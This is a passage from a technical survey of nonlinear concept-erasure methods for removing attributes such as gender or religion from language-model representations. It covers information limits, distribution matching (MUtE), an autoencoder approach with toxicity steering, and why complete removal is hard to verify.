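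The earlier example of nurses and surgeons shows how much this correlation can lower accuracy. Half of the people are women, and 80% of women but only 20% of men are nurses. If a representation is independent of gender, any profession classifier that uses it must label the same share $q$ of women and men as nurses. At least $|0.8 - q|$ of the women and $|q - 0.2|$ of the men then get the wrong label, so the average error is at least 30%. No removal method that achieves this independence can therefore allow more than 70% accuracy, even if a classifier could predict every profession perfectly from the original vectors.

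### How much information can survive

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, derive a general limit that does not depend on a task. Write $R$ for the treated representation. Because $R$ is computed from $X$ alone, independence from the attribute $Z$ implies

$$I(R; X) = I(R; X \mid Z) \le H(X \mid Z)$$

The left-hand side is the information that $R$ retains about $X$, and the right-hand side is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once the attribute is known. Each bit that $R$ retains beyond this limit reveals at least one bit about the attribute.

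The four points contain 2 bits of information. Knowing the label leaves two equally likely points, so at most 1 bit can survive complete removal of the label. Deleting the second entry hides the label from every classifier and keeps that 1 bit, because the first entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability for both labels. This deletion is an ordinary projection, but INLP, LEACE and mean projection would not find it because the class means are already equal.

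Chowdhury and colleagues show how to reach the limit when there are finitely many possible representations, each belongs to only one group, and the groups' lists of probabilities are the same up to reordering. Their method matches each group's representations one to one with a shared set of outputs. If the lists differ, it assigns representations to outputs partly at random so that every group produces the same distribution. Finding the matching that retains the most information is NP-hard, but a fast greedy method comes within 0.53 bits of the best result for two distributions.

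Information in this sense may not be useful. If every representation in a group is equally likely, any random one-to-one matching reaches the limit, even one that mixes all the nurses in with the surgeons. A simple classifier could then no longer identify the professions, although the treated vectors still contain all the permitted information.

The conditions also fail in practice, where the distributions must be estimated from samples. Chowdhury and colleagues tried the method on gender in GloVe vectors and on religion in OpenAI embeddings of online comments. It left less of these attributes recoverable than LEACE, INLP and earlier nonlinear methods did, and the original vectors could be reconstructed about as well as after the earlier nonlinear methods. They also used the comment embeddings to predict toxicity. After treatment, the predictions depended less on religion, and their error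 rose only slightly.

### Matching whole distributions

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends one-to-one matching to continuous vectors. The method first predicts which group a vector belongs to, then applies a sequence of steps that gradually turn each group's distribution into the same normal distribution. Each step rotates all vectors in the same way, then stretches or compresses each entry separately for each group so that it follows a standard normal distribution.

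Each group's map is invertible, so applying one group's map and then the inverse of another's converts a vector from the first group to the second, for example from male to female. Saillenfest did this with 628 short biographies and turned the resulting vectors back into text. About 85% of the gendered words then matched the new gender, compared with 65% after matching means and covariances and 46% after adding the mean difference. But the text also differed more from the original, in one case changing a doctorate from the University of South Carolina to one from "Eric University in Pennsylvania".

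Saillenfest tested removing gender from GloVe vectors and BERT representations of biographies, race from representations of tweets, and religion from representations of online comments. Afterwards, nonlinear classifiers did about as well as always guessing the majority class on all four. The amount of other information lost varied with the data. Profession accuracy on the biographies dropped from 80.0% to 70.2%, much less than with two earlier neural methods, FaRM (55.4%) and KRaM (51.2%). On the tweets, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.0%, slightly more than with FaRM (73.3%) and KRaM (73.1%). In GloVe, similarity ratings were as accurate as before, but only 19% of each word's closest neighbours (the nearest 1% of the vocabulary) stayed the same.

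The removal would be complete only if the method always predicted the right group. A misclassified vector goes through the wrong map, so the final distributions differ slightly. Saillenfest proves that these errors prevent exact convergence and shows experimentally that the remaining difference is small. The method also handles only one attribute with a fixed set of values.

### Giving the attribute to a decoder

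Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses $x$ into a treated representation $r$, and its decoder network reconstructs $x$ from $r$ and the true attribute label. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between $r$ and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder does not need to store it in $r$.

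In the four-point example, the encoder can output $x_1$ and the decoder can recover $x_2$ by multiplying $x_1$ by the label. The reconstruction is perfect, and $x_1$ is independent of the label. Simai and colleagues prove that whenever both conditions hold, the treated representation retains $H(X \mid Z)$, the maximum under Chowdhury and colleagues' limit.

The method uses reconstruction error to measure how much information it retains, whereas Obliviator uses HSIC for this as well. HSIC is a poor measure of retained information because it depends on scale. Multiplying a representation by a tiny number loses no information but brings its HSIC with the original vectors close to zero.

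Simai and colleagues compared the two methods on the biographies at similar levels of gender leakage. The Obliviator column covers versions with and without profession labels, which the autoencoder does not use.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56 to 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56 to 65% |
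| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50 to 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66 to 74% |

The autoencoder retained more profession accuracy in every row. But the LLaMA figures are not evidence of complete removal, because 63% is clearly above the accuracy of about 54% from always guessing the majority class.

The theory assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, but profession, for example, is correlated with gender. Simai and colleagues examined what happens when this assumption fails, using artificial data in which one of three hidden quantities was correlated with the attribute. As they increased the correlation, accuracy in predicting the attribute stayed at chance and the other two quantities survived. However, the treated representation kept less and less of the correlated quantity, as it must to be independent of the attribute.

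The decoder can also steer a language model by reconstructing a vector with a different label. In the example, changing the label from 1 to −1 moves $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$. Simai and colleagues add only the difference between the reconstructions with the old and new labels to the model's own vector, so that reconstruction errors don't build up during text generation. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074 and raised perplexity from 3.44 to 3.81. Matching means and covariances gave a toxicity of 0.078 and a perplexity of 3.94 when the text stayed equally close to the topic. At the strongest setting, both methods reached a toxicity of 0.018, with a perplexity of 6.86 for the decoder and 7.66 for matching.

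### Is general nonlinear removal intractable?

The LEACE paper conjectured in 2023 that removing an attribute so that no nonlinear classifier can recover it is intractable in general. This must refer to removal that keeps the vectors useful. Newer methods show that such removal is possible on some data, at least against the classifiers tried so far. On BERT representations of biographies, MUtE and the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at 70% to 74%, while classifiers predicted gender about as accurately as always guessing the majority gender.

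These results do not refute the conjecture, because none of the methods guarantees independence for real data. Obliviator and the autoencoder minimize an estimate of dependence computed from a limited sample, and their training may stop at a poor solution. The construction by Chowdhury and colleagues needs known distributions, and MUtE needs perfect group predictions. The NP-hardness of the matching problem is weak evidence for the conjecture, because it concerns how much information one can retain, and with known distributions even an imperfect matching hides the attribute completely.

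A better reason for caution is that nonlinear guarding is hard to verify. Comparing class means is enough to check linear guarding by loss, but no comparable formula covers every nonlinear classifier, and training more of them can miss a leak. Suppose the label is the product of ten entries out of 300, each independently 1 or −1. Any nine of the ten reveal nothing about the label, so finding some of them doesn't improve a classifier's predictions, and there are more than $10^{18}$ sets of ten to consider. With the Gaussian kernel used above, HSIC also falls from 0.187 for a product of two entries to 0.0002 for a product of ten, even if the vector has no other entries. A training penalty based on HSIC would then have little effect, although the label is still completely recoverable.
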